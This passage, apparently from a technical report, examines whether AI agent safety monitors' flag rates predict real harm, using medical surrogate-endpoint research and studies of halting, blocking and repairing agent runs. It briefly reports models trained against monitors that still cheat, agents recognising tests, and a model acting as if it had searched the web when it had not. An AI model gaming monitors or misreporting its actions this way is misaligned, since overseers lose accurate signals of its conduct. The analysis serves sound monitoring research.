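This problem can remain even as a monitor improves. Baker and Kramer prove the same point about surrogate endpoints with an example in *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* (2003). They plot the surrogate on the horizontal axis and the true endpoint on the vertical axis, and assume a perfect correlation within each treatment group, so each group's patients lie exactly on a straight line. The two lines can still have different slopes. If the new treatment's line is steep enough, its patients can have a lower average surrogate value than the other group but a higher average true endpoint.

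For example, the old version of an agent might leak exactly 2 customer records for each point of its risk score, and the new version exactly 4. If the average score falls from 30 to 20, the average leak rises from 60 records to 80. Baker and Kramer suggest that the slopes could differ if the treatment lowers the measured surrogate without affecting the true endpoint. An agent that has learned to write terse notes might score half as much for the same behaviour, and a monitor that reads the notes would then miss a real increase in leaks.

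Even a monitor with an AUROC of 1 can misjudge a system change, because AUROC depends only on the order of scores within one version. Suppose 10% of the old version's runs are harmful and score 0.9, while the rest score 0.2. In the new version, 20% are harmful and score 0.4, while the rest score 0.1. The monitor ranks runs perfectly in both versions. But its average score falls from 0.27 to 0.16 as the share of harmful runs doubles, and an alarm threshold of 0.5 catches every harmful run in the old version and none in the new one.

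Baker and Kramer see two ways to get the right answer. Either the lines coincide, which is Prentice's full capture, or researchers can predict both lines accurately from earlier studies. They think such predictions are seldom possible, because estimates of the lines are noisy and each new treatment is likely to have its own line. They similarly object that the trial-level method rarely has enough trials.

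### What produces the surrogate paradox

The extreme case is the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves the surrogate but makes the outcome worse. Chen, Geng and Jia named it in *Criteria for surrogate end points* (2007) and showed that it can occur even with surrogates that satisfy several of the formal definitions then in use. Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues list three situations that can lead to it in *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* (2023). Milder versions of these situations explain why a surrogate may simply fail to predict a treatment's effect.

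The treatment may affect the outcome directly, by a route that bypasses the surrogate. Hormone replacement therapy with oestrogen and progestin lowers cholesterol, and people with low cholesterol generally have less heart disease. But when researchers compared the therapy with a placebo, the women who took hormones had more cardiac events. Baker and Kramer think the hormones probably made blood in the coronary arteries more likely to clot, which a cholesterol test doesn't detect. Statins also lower cholesterol, and they do prevent cardiac events, so a surrogate that correctly predicts the effect of one class of drug can be wrong about another.

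Giving an agent a memory of earlier conversations might produce a direct effect. The agent searches the customer database less often, so the score from a monitor that tracks searches falls. But the agent now sometimes repeats one customer's details to another, which it could not do before.

How much a direct effect weakens a surrogate depends on how that effect varies from drug to drug. Buyse, Saad and colleagues point out that if every drug in a class carried the same risk of fatal side effects, a larger effect on the surrogate could still predict better survival. If the risk grew in proportion to the effect on the surrogate, the survival benefit might vanish. If it grew faster still, larger effects on the surrogate would go with worse survival in the trial-level plot, possibly with an R² close to 1. Squaring a correlation removes its sign, so a developer has to check the slope as well.

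Direct effects can also be beneficial, in which case the surrogate makes a good treatment look bad. DeMets's *Role and Potential of Surrogate Outcomes* describes a trial of tight blood-sugar control in 1,441 people with diabetes. The surrogate for loss of sight was the number of microaneurysms, small deformities in the retina's blood vessels. Its early trend was unfavourable, but longer follow-up showed that tight control clearly reduced visual impairment. Similarly, an agent trained to look up who may see a file before sending it might leak less but open sensitive records more often, which would raise its monitor score.

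**Common causes.** Something else may drive both the surrogate and the outcome. In breast cancer, the stage of the tumour, its spread to the lymph nodes and its hormone and HER2 status all affect both the chance of a complete response and the chance of a relapse. Patients with a low-risk cancer will tend to do well on both counts even if a drug's effects on the two are unrelated. The hazard ratio of 0.44 is not adjusted for any of these factors. (In 2000, Buyse and colleagues took a high individual-level R² as a sign that two endpoints were probably linked causally. The 2022 review is more cautious, because common causes can produce the same association.)

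For a monitor, the obvious common cause is a dangerous request, which raises both the score and the chance of harm. In the earlier invented example with sensitive and routine tasks, 26% of the old version's flagged runs end in harm, compared with 10.6% of its unflagged runs, so the monitor looks useful. But among tasks of the same type, flagged runs are no more likely to end in harm than unflagged ones. The new version cuts flags from 35% of runs to 10%, but the harm rate stays at 16%. This is a realistic worry because a rule based only on task type would have done about as well as Dhodapkar and Pishori's monitor.

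A surrogate can mislead through **non-transitivity**, when the treatment changes the surrogate in some patients but the surrogate affects the outcome in others. Baker and Kramer's example is a trial of finasteride, a drug for preventing prostate cancer, with developing the disease as the surrogate for dying from it. Fewer men developed prostate cancer on finasteride than on placebo, but a larger share of those who did had high-grade cancer, which is more likely to kill. If low-grade cancers carry almost no risk of death, a drug that mainly prevents those will improve the surrogate without saving many lives. Baker and Kramer give no figures for deaths from prostate cancer, so the trial shows only how a drug could reduce cases while increasing deaths.

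They write the outcome as a product, ω × π × φ, which also works for flags. ω is the share of runs that the monitor flags, π is the share of flagged runs that are of a dangerous kind, and φ is the chance that a run of that kind ends in harm. For example, a monitor might flag 200 of every 1,000 runs for opening customer records. In 150 of them, the agent was only exploring and would never have sent anything out. In the other 50, the task requires the agent to send a report based on the records, and 40% of these runs leak data. That makes 20 leaks per 1,000 runs (0.20 × 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.02).

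A new prompt stops the agent from opening records it doesn't need, which removes 120 of the harmless flags. Flags fall by 60%, but there are still 20 leaks (0.08 × 0.625 × 0.40 = 0.02). If the longer prompt also made the agent a little more careless with its reports, so that half of them leaked, leaks would rise to 25 even though flags had fallen, which would be a surrogate paradox.

A fourth problem arises when people act on the surrogate. After surgery, doctors may give stronger drugs to patients without a complete response, which can hide a real link between response and survival. Similarly, stopping flagged runs changes how they end.

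### Asking whether the paradox is likely

The statistician Tyler VanderWeele turned the three causes into questions that researchers can ask about any proposed surrogate. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* (MacCormick, Czanner and Faragher, 2015) sets out these questions. A developer can also test the answers by replay.

| VanderWeele's question | For a monitor | A way to find out |
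|---|---|---|
| Might the treatment harm patients directly, other than through the surrogate? | Might the change cause harm that the score doesn't reflect? | Continue both versions from the same prefixes and compare how often they end in harm |
| Might confounding explain why the surrogate goes with the true endpoint? | Might the request raise both the score and the harm? | Compare high-scoring and low-scoring attempts at the same task |
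| Might the treatment affect the surrogate in different people from those in whom the surrogate affects the true endpoint? | Might the change lower scores mainly in runs that were going to end well? | Find the tasks whose scores fell, then measure harm under both versions in fresh attempts at them |

The attempts in the last row have to be new because some scores will have fallen by chance, and those same attempts may also have ended well by chance.

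If the answer to all three questions is "probably not", researchers can have more confidence in the surrogate. MacCormick and colleagues add that the underlying conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a surrogate can fail one of them and still correctly show the direction of the effect. The answers also depend on judgement. A doctor who prescribed encainide in 1988 might well have answered "probably not" three times, and people who have just designed a system change are poorly placed to imagine what else it does. The experiments in the table are therefore more useful than the questions alone.

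Shafie Khorassani and colleagues describe ways to use past trials to estimate the probability that the next trial will show a better surrogate and a worse outcome. That probability depends on how large the effects are and how closely they correlate. As an illustration, suppose that system changes are as likely to increase harm as to reduce it, and likewise for flags, and that both effects follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution and tend to go in the same direction. Even at a trial-level R² of 0.9, about 10% of the changes that reduced flags would increase harm. The figure would be 25% at an R² of 0.5, and 44% at 0.03, the value for complete tumour response. If nearly all changes brought large improvements in both flags and harm, such reversals would be rare even with a weak correlation. So a high R² lowers the risk without removing it, and a team whose changes have small or mixed effects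 should expect some reversals.

### When evidence about single runs is enough

Individual-level evidence is still useful for managing patients, according to Buyse, Saad and colleagues, while trial-level evidence is useful for developing drugs. A doctor who wants to know which patients are likely to relapse needs a good predictor, whether or not it would also rank drugs correctly.

Individual-level evidence is enough for ranking runs for review, where it makes no difference whether the request or the agent's conduct raised the score. It is also enough for deciding which runs to record in more detail, or for forecasting how many of tomorrow's runs will end in harm, provided neither the system nor the mix of tasks changes. After a system change, the developer has to check that the monitor still ranks runs well, because the evidence came from the old version.

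Using a monitor to decide which runs to stop requires evidence that it predicts how single runs turn out, and also evidence that stopping them helps. Buyse, Saad and colleagues want randomised trials even of treatment that doctors choose based on a patient's tumour response, because knowing who is at risk doesn't show that a different treatment would help.

Researchers disagree about early screening, where surrogates are used only to choose which candidates go on to a full test. DeMets is sceptical of surrogates in the large trials used to decide whether a treatment works, but gives them an important role in small early trials, such as for finding a dose or checking whether a drug has any effect. Baker and Kramer object that even there, researchers should not draw conclusions from a surrogate supported only by its correlation with the outcome within a group.

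For a developer with twenty candidate prompts and the budget to measure final outcomes for three, DeMets's position seems more practical. A bad choice wastes a test or discards a good prompt, but it doesn't release a dangerous one, as long as the developer measures harm for all three and is willing to reject them all. How much the screening helps still depends on the trial-level link. The three lowest-scoring prompts would probably be among the safest if that link were as strong as it is for disease-free survival, but they would be little better than a random pick if it were as weak as it is for complete tumour response.

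## Does acting on an early warning prevent the harm?

An accurate warning prevents harm only if the response to it works. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) tested two simple responses on agents that answer questions and do simulated housework. The monitor, called a critic, is a small language model trained on steps from earlier runs to predict whether a run will fail. Its AUROC was 0.94 on question-answering and research tasks that were not in its training data.

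When the critic put the chance of failure above 60%, the software either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or let the action stand and warned the agent that it might lead to failure. The software could step in up to three times per run. The researchers tried each response with and without a correction for the critic's overconfidence, which made four settings. The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed without the critic, then with it in the best of the four settings.

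| Benchmark | Qwen-3-8B | GLM-4.7 | MiniMax-M2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA (questions that combine several facts) | 57.0% → 54.7% | 70.3% → 70.3% | 64.0% → 38.5% |
| GAIA (research with web and other tools) | 18.9% → 14.5% | 34.4% → 31.1% | 46.7% → 16.7% |
| ALFWorld (simulated housework) | 5.8% → 8.6% | 14.7% → 15.8% | 16.1% → 16.6% |

On HotPotQA, MiniMax lost about 26 points and GLM lost none. With the critic's uncorrected scores, the software interrupted MiniMax about 2.8 times per task and GLM 2.5 times to undo steps, so the number of interruptions doesn't explain the difference. MiniMax tended to get stuck redoing its work until it ran out of steps, and the share of questions it never answered rose from 3% to 46%.

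The timing of the software's interventions also made little difference. In a separate comparison on HotPotQA, Qwen scored 51% with the critic and 49% when the software undid steps at random at the same rate, both below the 57% it scored unaided. Even a perfect critic that intervened only in runs that were going to fail would have raised the success rate on this benchmark by 4 to 8 percentage points.

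All the disruptions came in runs where the unaided agent had reached the right answer within its first two steps. Vasudev and colleagues therefore advise against stepping in early. But that rule may not suit every task. On ALFWorld, Qwen scored 4.3% when only later steps were undone, compared with 5.8% unaided.

The 2.8-point gain on ALFWorld is less certain than the losses. If the response had no effect, a gain that large would occur by chance 1.4% of the time. But this was the best result from four settings, and the usual correction for trying four would require that probability to be below 1.25%.

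### Recoveries and disruptions

Suppose an agent attempts the same tasks with and without the response. Let p be the share that fail without it, r the share of those failures that the response turns into successes, and d the share of successes that it turns into failures. The success rate then changes by

p r − (1 − p) d.

The response helps if p r > (1 − p) d. Collecting the terms in p gives p (r + d) > d, or

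p > d / (r + d).

Vasudev and colleagues recommend estimating these quantities in a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks. In their pilot on 50 ALFWorld tasks with Qwen, r was about 12% and d about 56%, so the threshold was 0.56 / 0.68, or about 82%. The agent failed 89% of the time, which is above the threshold. The formula gives a gain of about 4.5 points, even though the response ruined more than half of the successes, because the agent rarely succeeded. All four settings then produced gains on the full set of 202 tasks.

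Within the pilot, the inequality only restates whether success went up, since it holds whenever recoveries outnumber disruptions. It becomes a prediction when someone applies the pilot's r and d to other tasks, but the pilot is too small to measure d well. The published percentages are consistent with 150 runs, of which 16 succeeded without the response and 9 of those 16 failed with it. If those are the counts, the 95% confidence interval for d runs from 33% to 77%, and the threshold could be anywhere from 73% to 87% even if r were exactly 12%.

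The study also lacks a control in which tasks are simply rerun. Even without a response to the warning, a rerun will turn some failures into successes and some successes into failures by chance. By the paper's estimate, picking the better of two attempts would raise Qwen's success on HotPotQA from 57% to 68%. If both are ordinary attempts, about 11 tasks in 100 go from failure to success by luck, and about as many go the other way. In one comparison of 100 tasks, Vasudev and colleagues counted 7 recoveries and 11 disruptions, so luck could account for most of the disruptions. A smaller analysis in the same paper implies about half as much luck. The net change in success is still a fair measure, because luck cancels out on average, but r and d each include the effects of luck as well as those of the response.

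### When harm costs more than a spoiled task

Vasudev and colleagues measured failed tasks, and their inequality gives a rescued task and a ruined one equal weight. In safety the two sides are seldom equal, since a leak of customer records can cost far more than an unfinished summary. Now let p be the share of runs that would end in harm if left alone, r the share of those in which the response prevents the harm, and d the share of harmless runs whose task it spoils. If a harm costs H and a spoiled task costs K, the response is worthwhile when

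p r H > (1 − p) d K, or p > d K / (r H + d K).

When H equals K, this is the original condition. If one harm is as bad as 100 spoiled tasks, the r and d from the ALFWorld pilot give a threshold of 4.5% instead of 82%. So a response could be worth using to prevent leaks even if it would be a foolish way to improve task success.

This leaves out the harm that a response can cause. An agent that has to abandon one route may choose a worse one. If e is the share of otherwise harmless runs that the response makes harmful, the condition becomes

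p r H > (1 − p) (e H + d K).

As H grows, spoiled tasks stop mattering and the condition approaches p > e / (r + e), which is the original inequality with new harms in place of disruptions. If 1% of runs would end in harm and the response prevents half of those harms, e has to stay below about 0.5%, and a larger H doesn't relax that limit.

Acting on a warning sometimes makes things less safe. In *AgentGuard* (2026), three reviewers judged the effect of guardrails on 300 runs by coding agents. Safety improved in 129 runs and got worse in 7, or 2.3%. That is a good trade where many runs are dangerous, but if only 1% were dangerous and the guardrails harmed the rest at the same rate, they would harm more runs than they helped.

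### Halting and correcting

Halting a run avoids most of the trouble that Vasudev and colleagues reported, because a stopped agent can't mishandle a correction. If the monitor flags the run before the agent sends the email, halting keeps the email from going out. With halting, r in the formula is roughly the share of harmful runs that the monitor flags in time, d is roughly its false-alarm rate, and e is usually close to zero. With the detection and false-alarm rates that Dhodapkar and Pishori reported, and harm in 1% of runs, halting is worthwhile if one leak is more than about 12 times as bad as one spoiled task.

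Even so, a halt may only postpone the harm, since the user may restart the task or finish it with an unmonitored tool. It can also leave work in a dangerous state, such as a half-completed database change. Undoing a step works in even fewer cases. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that restoring an agent's state doesn't reverse what the agent has already done to outside tools. Designers can allow for this by setting a monitor's sensitivity according to the type of action. In *AgentTether* (2026), the monitor is most sensitive to destructive actions and least sensitive to information gathering.

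Blocking a single action, as Claude Code's auto mode does, combines the two approaches. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared blocking with advice. A language model predicted the consequences of an action before the agent took it. In the advisory version, the agent could consult the prediction but was free to ignore it. In the blocking version, a gate checked each action and sent risky ones back for revision.

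Blocking raised all four agents' safety scores on digital office work by 3 to 10 points out of 100, while advice changed them by between −3 and +3. But on household tasks, blocking raised the share of tasks completed safely for only one agent, from 20% to 33%, and lowered it for the other three by up to 7 percentage points. Blocking also used about six times as many tokens on the office tasks, and one agent's task-completion score fell by 8 points.

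Some of the safety gains persisted when Zhao and colleagues corrupted the predictions. An agent may therefore behave more safely just because a warning makes it reconsider, even if the warning is wrong.

### Repairing runs

More selective responses have done better. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, used fixed checks that, for example, recalculate a total from the agent's tool results. If a check failed, the software returned the agent to its last fact-gathering step to continue from there. Unlike Vasudev and colleagues, Dubey included a plain second attempt as a comparison, which rescued 16% of 55 failed runs. Telling the agent which check had failed rescued 45%. Over all 120 runs, success rose from 52% to 73%.

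The repair broke no correct runs because the checks flagged none. With d at zero, the threshold is also zero, so any recovery is a gain. But a check on a total can run only after the agent has stated the total, so it detects an existing mistake rather than predicting a future one. That is early enough only if nobody has used the total yet. Some faults also couldn't be repaired. When a tool was broken, retrying returned the same bad result, and the only benefit of intervening was to end the run sooner.

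Ji, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Sentry*, used replay to measure the effect of a response directly. Their system checks the agent's recent steps for faults such as loops and offers advice based on earlier recoveries. At 200 points where the system had offered advice, they continued the run twice, once with the advice and once without. The final score was higher with the advice in 74 pairs, lower in 25 and the same in 101. Some of these differences will be due to chance, but chance alone is very unlikely to produce a split of 74 to 25.

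The fault cleared up in 60.5% of runs with advice and 33.5% of runs without it, so more than half of the recoveries with advice might have happened anyway. It was also important to check whether the agent needed help before stepping in. On a shopping benchmark, the agent earned an average reward of 0.170 unaided, 0.468 with the full system, and 0.136 when the system stepped in without that check.

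A live experiment at Meta shows that a recovery rate can mislead without a comparison group. Nanda, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Wink*, split real traffic to a coding agent in half for 15 days and corrected misbehaviour in only one half. A language model judged that the agent had recovered in 91% of the runs that received a single correction. Yet the rate of failed tool calls was 5.07% in the corrected half and 5.29% in the other, a relative reduction of about 4%. The two measures differ in scope, since failed calls also occur in runs that the system never flags. But only the difference in failed calls shows what the corrections changed, because it compares corrected with uncorrected traffic.

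### Acting early in cancer

Oncologists have run this kind of experiment on early warnings that were clearly informative. When ovarian cancer returns, blood levels of the protein CA-125 often rise months before the woman feels any symptoms. Rustin, van der Burg and colleagues (2010), in *Early versus delayed treatment of relapsed ovarian cancer (MRC OV05/EORTC 55955)*, tested whether starting chemotherapy in response to this rise helps. They measured CA-125 every three months in 1,442 women in remission, but kept the results from the women and their doctors. When a woman's level passed twice the upper limit of normal, they chose at random whether to tell her doctor, who then started treatment, or to say nothing until she visibly relapsed.

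The early group started chemotherapy 4.8 months sooner but lived no longer. Median survival was 25.7 months with early treatment and 27.1 months with delayed treatment, and the hazard ratio for death was 0.98 (confidence interval 0.80 to 1.20). Quality of life deteriorated sooner with early treatment, after 3.2 months compared with 5.8 months with delayed treatment, according to the review *Management of relapsed ovarian cancer*.

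Two critics, Morris and Monk, suggested that the patients had received ineffective drugs. In a reply also titled *Early versus delayed treatment of relapsed ovarian cancer* (2011), Rustin and colleagues said that doctors had chosen the best treatment available at the time. Both sides could be partly right. EORTC's *Delaying chemotherapy can benefit women with relapsed ovarian cancer* (2010) explains that doctors can treat this relapse but usually can't cure it. The trial can't show what a better drug would have achieved if given early.

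Smerage, Barlow and colleagues (2014), in *Circulating tumor cells and response to chemotherapy in metastatic breast cancer*, report a similar trial, SWOG S0500, of changing the treatment instead of starting it sooner. The marker was the number of tumour cells in a blood sample. In 123 women the count was still high after 21 days of chemotherapy, and chance decided whether they stayed on the same drug or switched to another. Median survival was 10.7 months for those who stayed and 12.5 months for those who switched, a difference well within chance. (With so few women, the trial could have missed a moderate benefit.)

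The cell count itself predicted survival very well. Median survival was 35 months for women whose count was never high, 23 months for those whose count fell, and 13 months for those whose count stayed high. In The ASCO Post's *Early Change in Chemotherapy Based on Elevated Circulating Tumor Cells*, Daniel Hayes, one of the investigators, quoted a colleague who concluded that the technology had worked but the treatment had failed.

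In the KATHERINE trial, acting on a marker did save lives. Geyer, Untch and colleagues (2025), in *Survival with Trastuzumab Emtansine in Residual HER2-Positive Breast Cancer*, studied patients whose marker was cancer remaining in the breast or armpit after drug treatment and surgery. The trial randomly assigned them to continue with trastuzumab, which they had already had, or to receive trastuzumab emtansine, which links the same antibody to a cell-killing drug. After seven years, 89.1% of patients on trastuzumab emtansine were alive, compared with 84.4% of those on trastuzumab (hazard ratio 0.66, confidence interval 0.51 to 0.87). Severe side effects occurred in 26.1% of patients on trastuzumab emtansine and 15.7% of those on trastuzumab.

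The marker in KATHERINE was the lack of a complete response, so a measurement with a trial-level R-squared of only 0.03 can still identify patients whom a good drug will help. In KATHERINE, unlike in the other two trials, doctors had a more effective drug to offer. That drug was T-DM1, and a later one, T-DXd, has since done better, according to CancerNetwork's *Adjuvant T-DXd Improves Efficacy vs T-DM1 in HER2-Positive Breast Cancer*. But because KATHERINE included only patients with remaining cancer, it doesn't show that they benefit more than patients without it would. Similarly, an experiment limited to flagged runs wouldn't show that intervening helps those runs more than it would help unflagged ones.

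### How responses distort the link between flags and harm

Acting on a marker also changes its apparent value as a surrogate. Buyse, Saad and colleagues give an example from advanced colorectal cancer. In ten trials from a time when patients had few treatment options left after their cancer progressed, a treatment's effect on the time to progression predicted its effect on survival with an R-squared of 0.98. In a later analysis of 22 trials, the R-squared was 0.46. One likely reason is that doctors by then had more effective drugs to give after progression, though the trials also differed in other ways.

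Halting flagged runs can completely hide a relation between flags and harm. Suppose that, without halting, 50% of flagged runs and 2% of unflagged runs would end in harm under either version of a system, and that halting always prevents the harm.

| | Runs flagged | Harm if nobody steps in | Harm if every flagged run stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 20% | 11.6% | 1.6% |
| New version | 10% | 6.8% | 1.8% |

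The new version is much safer, and the fall in flags correctly reflects that. But when the monitor halts flagged runs, harm appears to rise slightly, because all the remaining harm comes from unflagged runs and the new version has more of them.

Responding to flags can also create a relation between flags and harm where none existed. When Vasudev and colleagues undid 20% of Qwen's steps at random, its success rate on HotPotQA fell from 57% to 48%. Undoing 50% lowered it to 42%. Suppose a monitor raised flags at random, more often for some versions of an agent than for others, and undid a step at each flag. The versions with more flags would fail more often, so the monitor would seem to be an excellent surrogate for failure, although its scores contain no information. If it halted runs instead, the versions with more flags would cause less harm, because fewer of their runs would finish. A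 developer therefore has to measure harm with the response switched off to learn whether flags track harm across versions.

### Randomising the response

The most direct way to test whether a response prevents harm is to randomly assign each run to have the monitor either act on its flags or only record them. The developer then compares final outcomes between the two groups, counting each run in its assigned group even if the response came too late or the agent ignored it.

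As in the CA-125 trial, random assignment can wait until a run's first flag, because the monitor treats every run the same way until then. Waiting means the developer has to establish far fewer final outcomes. In the earlier example, 1% of runs end in harm and 7.5% of flags are correct. If the response prevents half of the harm in flagged runs, an experiment would need about 590 flagged runs in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Collecting them would take about 9,300 monitored runs, but the developer would have to establish the final outcome only for the roughly 1,180 flagged ones. Assigning all runs from the start would take about 10,500 runs, and the developer would have to establish the outcome of every one. However, that design would also measure any side effects on unflagged runs, such as delays.

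A third group that receives the response equally often but at random moments would separate the value of the monitor's timing from the effect of any interruption. Zhao and colleagues' corrupted predictions show why this group is worth including. If users tend to restart halted tasks, researchers should randomize whole tasks or users instead of single runs, so that a leak on the second attempt still counts against the response. The people who judge the outcomes shouldn't know which group a run was in. They should also record unfinished work, because otherwise a monitor that halts every run would appear to work perfectly.

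Some foreseeable harm will happen in the group where flags are only recorded. The CA-125 investigators could justify withholding early treatment because nobody knew whether it helped. The same reasoning can justify not intervening when an agent might waste an hour of computing, but hardly when it might publish medical records. In that case, a developer can run both groups in a simulated workplace, or hold the agent's outgoing emails for inspection while returning a normal confirmation. Holding the emails shows whether the agent would have sent the records, but the run may stop being realistic once the next step depends on a reply.

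## How would one test whether a monitor's verdict tracks real changes in safety?

A developer can test whether flags track harm by making many changes to a system, measuring how much each one lowers the flag rate and the harm rate, and checking whether the changes that reduce flags more also reduce harm more. No study published by early December 2026 appears to have done this for an early safety monitor. Other safety measures have a similar gap. The review *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) found that benchmarks rarely specify what real-world quantity their scores represent.

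The best worked method is Schultzberg's, which tests whether a product's offline scores predict its results with real users. Adapted to a monitor, the method has eight steps:

1. Define the class of system changes, such as edits to one agent's prompt, before looking at any results.
2. Fix the moment at which the monitor scores a run, the alarm threshold and the final outcome.
3. For each change, assign tasks at random to the old and new versions in a sandbox, where nothing the agent does can reach the outside world.
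4. Let the monitor record its flags without acting on them, because halting flagged runs can hide a relation between flags and harm or create a false one.
5. Have someone who can't see the flags decide how each run ended.
6. Record the fall in the flag rate and the fall in the harm rate, each with its standard error.
7. Estimate how the two falls are related across all the changes.
8. Use that relation to predict the fall in harm for changes left out of the estimate.

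Changes that training has optimised to lower the monitor's score need to be treated as a separate class. Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, trained coding models against monitors and found the same near-zero reading in models that cheated in 9% of their attempts and models that cheated in 94%.

### The outcome and the sandbox

Whoever judges the final outcome shouldn't see the monitor's score, and the monitor shouldn't see anything that reveals the outcome. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value*, measured the effect of one such leak. Their agents wrote tests for known software bugs. A good test fails on the buggy code, passes once the bug is fixed, and still fails after an unrelated change. The researchers checked this with fixes that neither the agents nor the language model judging their work had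 seen. The model predicted the outcome with an AUROC of 0.73 from the record of the run alone. Telling it how the test had behaved on the buggy code raised that by 0.10. A monitor given such information during validation but not in use will look better than it is.

The sandbox also has to resemble real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations with one OpenAI model and had its successor write the next reply. They compared the rate of misbehaviour in these replies with the rate after the successor's release. Their worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was of how often it would use the browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Their largest errors came mainly from differences between the simulated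 and real environments, not from changes in what users asked.

An agent may also behave differently if it recognises a test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it classified at least 98.9% of runs from traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. For coding agents, they had a language model imitate the tools' responses. A second model at first picked the imitation as the real run only 11.6% of the time, but giving the imitator the original conversation, a copy of the code, examples of past tool responses and read-only network access raised that rate to 49.5%, about what guessing would give.

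### When the monitor reads the run

The study closest to a trial-level test had a different purpose. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained eight chat models further on ordinary data, such as general instructions and maths problems, to make 138 new versions. In 84 of them, the share of harmful requests that the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points. The researchers had trained probes on each original model to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, and they applied these probes unchanged to the new versions, both at the last token of the user's request and at the last token before the answer.

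At the end of the request, the probe worked as well on the new versions as on the originals, so its performance did not show which versions had become more dangerous. The rank correlation, which compares only the order of the versions, was 0.16 between how well the probe separated harmful from harmless requests and how much compliance had risen. Just before the answer, it was −0.87. The probe's scores for harmful requests had moved towards the harmless side, and in the 84 more compliant versions the original threshold missed a median of 39% of harmful requests. A developer counting flags at that point would have seen fewer on the versions that complied more often. Yet at both points the probe still ranked harmful requests above harmless ones with an AUROC of at least 0.98.

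The study doesn't provide a trial-level R-squared for an early monitor, because its probes detect harmful requests rather than predict the model's answer, and its 138 versions come from only eight models. But it shows that reading a probe a few tokens earlier or later can turn no relation into a strong one in the wrong direction. A developer who knew the relation was reversed could still use it, which is a good reason to measure it before relying on flags.

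Other monitors may have the same weakness as the probe at the end of the request. If most of a monitor's flags fall on requests that the model refuses, as *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) finds, its flag rate will hardly move when a change affects only the requests that the model answers.

### How noise shrinks the relation

Schultzberg's example is a customer-support agent. The score is the share of sampled replies that an evaluation rates as correct, and the outcome is the share of tickets the agent resolves without a human. Each change to the agent has a true effect a on the score and a true effect b on the outcome, both in percentage points. For a monitor, a would be the fall in flags and b the fall in harm. Across past changes, a has a variance of 4, b has a variance of 0.09, and the true R-squared between them is 0.6.

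Nobody observes a and b directly, because every experiment is finite. With standard errors of 1 point for the score and 0.3 points for the outcome, noise raises the variances from 4 to 5 and from 0.09 to 0.18. If the two errors are unrelated, they add nothing to the covariance. The observed R-squared is then the true one multiplied by the share of each variance that is real:

observed R² = 4/5 × 0.09/0.18 × 0.6 = 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24.

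A developer who saw 0.24 might discard a useful score. The correction is to subtract the known noise from each variance before dividing:

corrected R² = cov(â, b̂)² / [(var(â) − s_a²) × (var(b̂) − s_b²)].

Here â and b̂ are the estimated effects, and s_a² and s_b² are the averages of their squared standard errors. In the example, the squared covariance is 0.216, and 0.216 / (4 × 0.09) recovers 0.6. Schultzberg also simulated histories of 200 changes in which the true R-squared was 0.5 and half of each variance was noise. On average, the uncorrected estimate was 0.37 too low and the corrected estimate was 0.03 too high, though single corrected estimates were typically off by about 0.17.

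The correction fails if the two errors are correlated, which is likely when the same runs supply both the flags and the harm, just as the same patients supplied both estimates in the ovarian cancer trials. In the support example, an error correlation of 0.3 raises the estimated R-squared from 0.6 to 0.86, and a correlation of 0.5 raises it to 0.98. A monitor could easily reach that level, since flags and harm have a correlation of about 0.58 among the old version's runs in the earlier warning-prompt example. The better a monitor sorts single runs, the more this correlation inflates its estimated value for judging changes.

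To keep the errors in the two counts from being correlated, a developer can count flags in one half of the runs and harm in the other. A developer who needs every run for both counts can estimate the covariance of the errors and subtract that as well. Each change also needs its own new runs of the old version. If every comparison reused the same batch of old runs, and that batch happened to contain too much harm, every change would look safer than it was.

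A record of past launches is poor evidence if the company tested only changes that had already passed an early check. Schultzberg works through a case in which the true R-squared is 0.6 and the log contains only changes with above-average scores. Before selection, the observed scores have a variance of 1.5, of which 1 is true variance and 0.5 is noise. Selection cuts the observed variance to about 0.55, so subtracting the noise leaves only about 0.05, and the estimated R-squared comes out as 1. The record therefore has to include changes that the developer tried and abandoned.

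Standard errors that are too small cause a less dangerous mistake. A developer can get them by running each task several times and treating the attempts as independent. When Schultzberg understated the noise by 20%, the estimated R-squared fell to 0.34, and the decision rule approved 4% of changes instead of 15%.

### From a fall in flags to a decision

Schultzberg's rule sorts changes into three groups. The developer releases a change on its score alone ("ship"), drops it ("kill"), or tries it in a live experiment with real users ("test"). Suppose a new change has a measured gain of x in the score, with standard error s. If true effects follow a normal distribution, the expected gain in the outcome is

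m(x) = μ_b + [cov(a, b) / (var(a) + s²)] × (x − μ_a),

where μ_a and μ_b are the average effects of past changes. The true gain varies around m(x) with variance

v = var(b) − cov(a, b)² / (var(a) + s²).

In the running example, the average effects are 0.5 points on the score and 0.05 on the outcome, and s is 1. The slope is then 0.093, and the standard deviation of the true gain is 0.22. A measured gain of 2 points predicts an outcome gain of 0.19 points, with a 19% chance that the outcome didn't improve. That chance drops to 10% at a measured gain of 2.94 points.

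This figure is the *surrogate threshold effect*, the smallest effect on the surrogate that predicts a benefit on the true endpoint at a chosen level of confidence. The developer ships changes above 2.94 points and drops those below −3.02 points, which have less than a 10% chance of helping. Changes between these thresholds need a live experiment. The table shows how much the threshold depends on the strength of the relation when the risk of a wrong decision is held at 10%.

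| True R-squared | Gain needed to ship | Shipped | Dropped | Tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.84 points | 2.6% | 0.4% | 97.0% |
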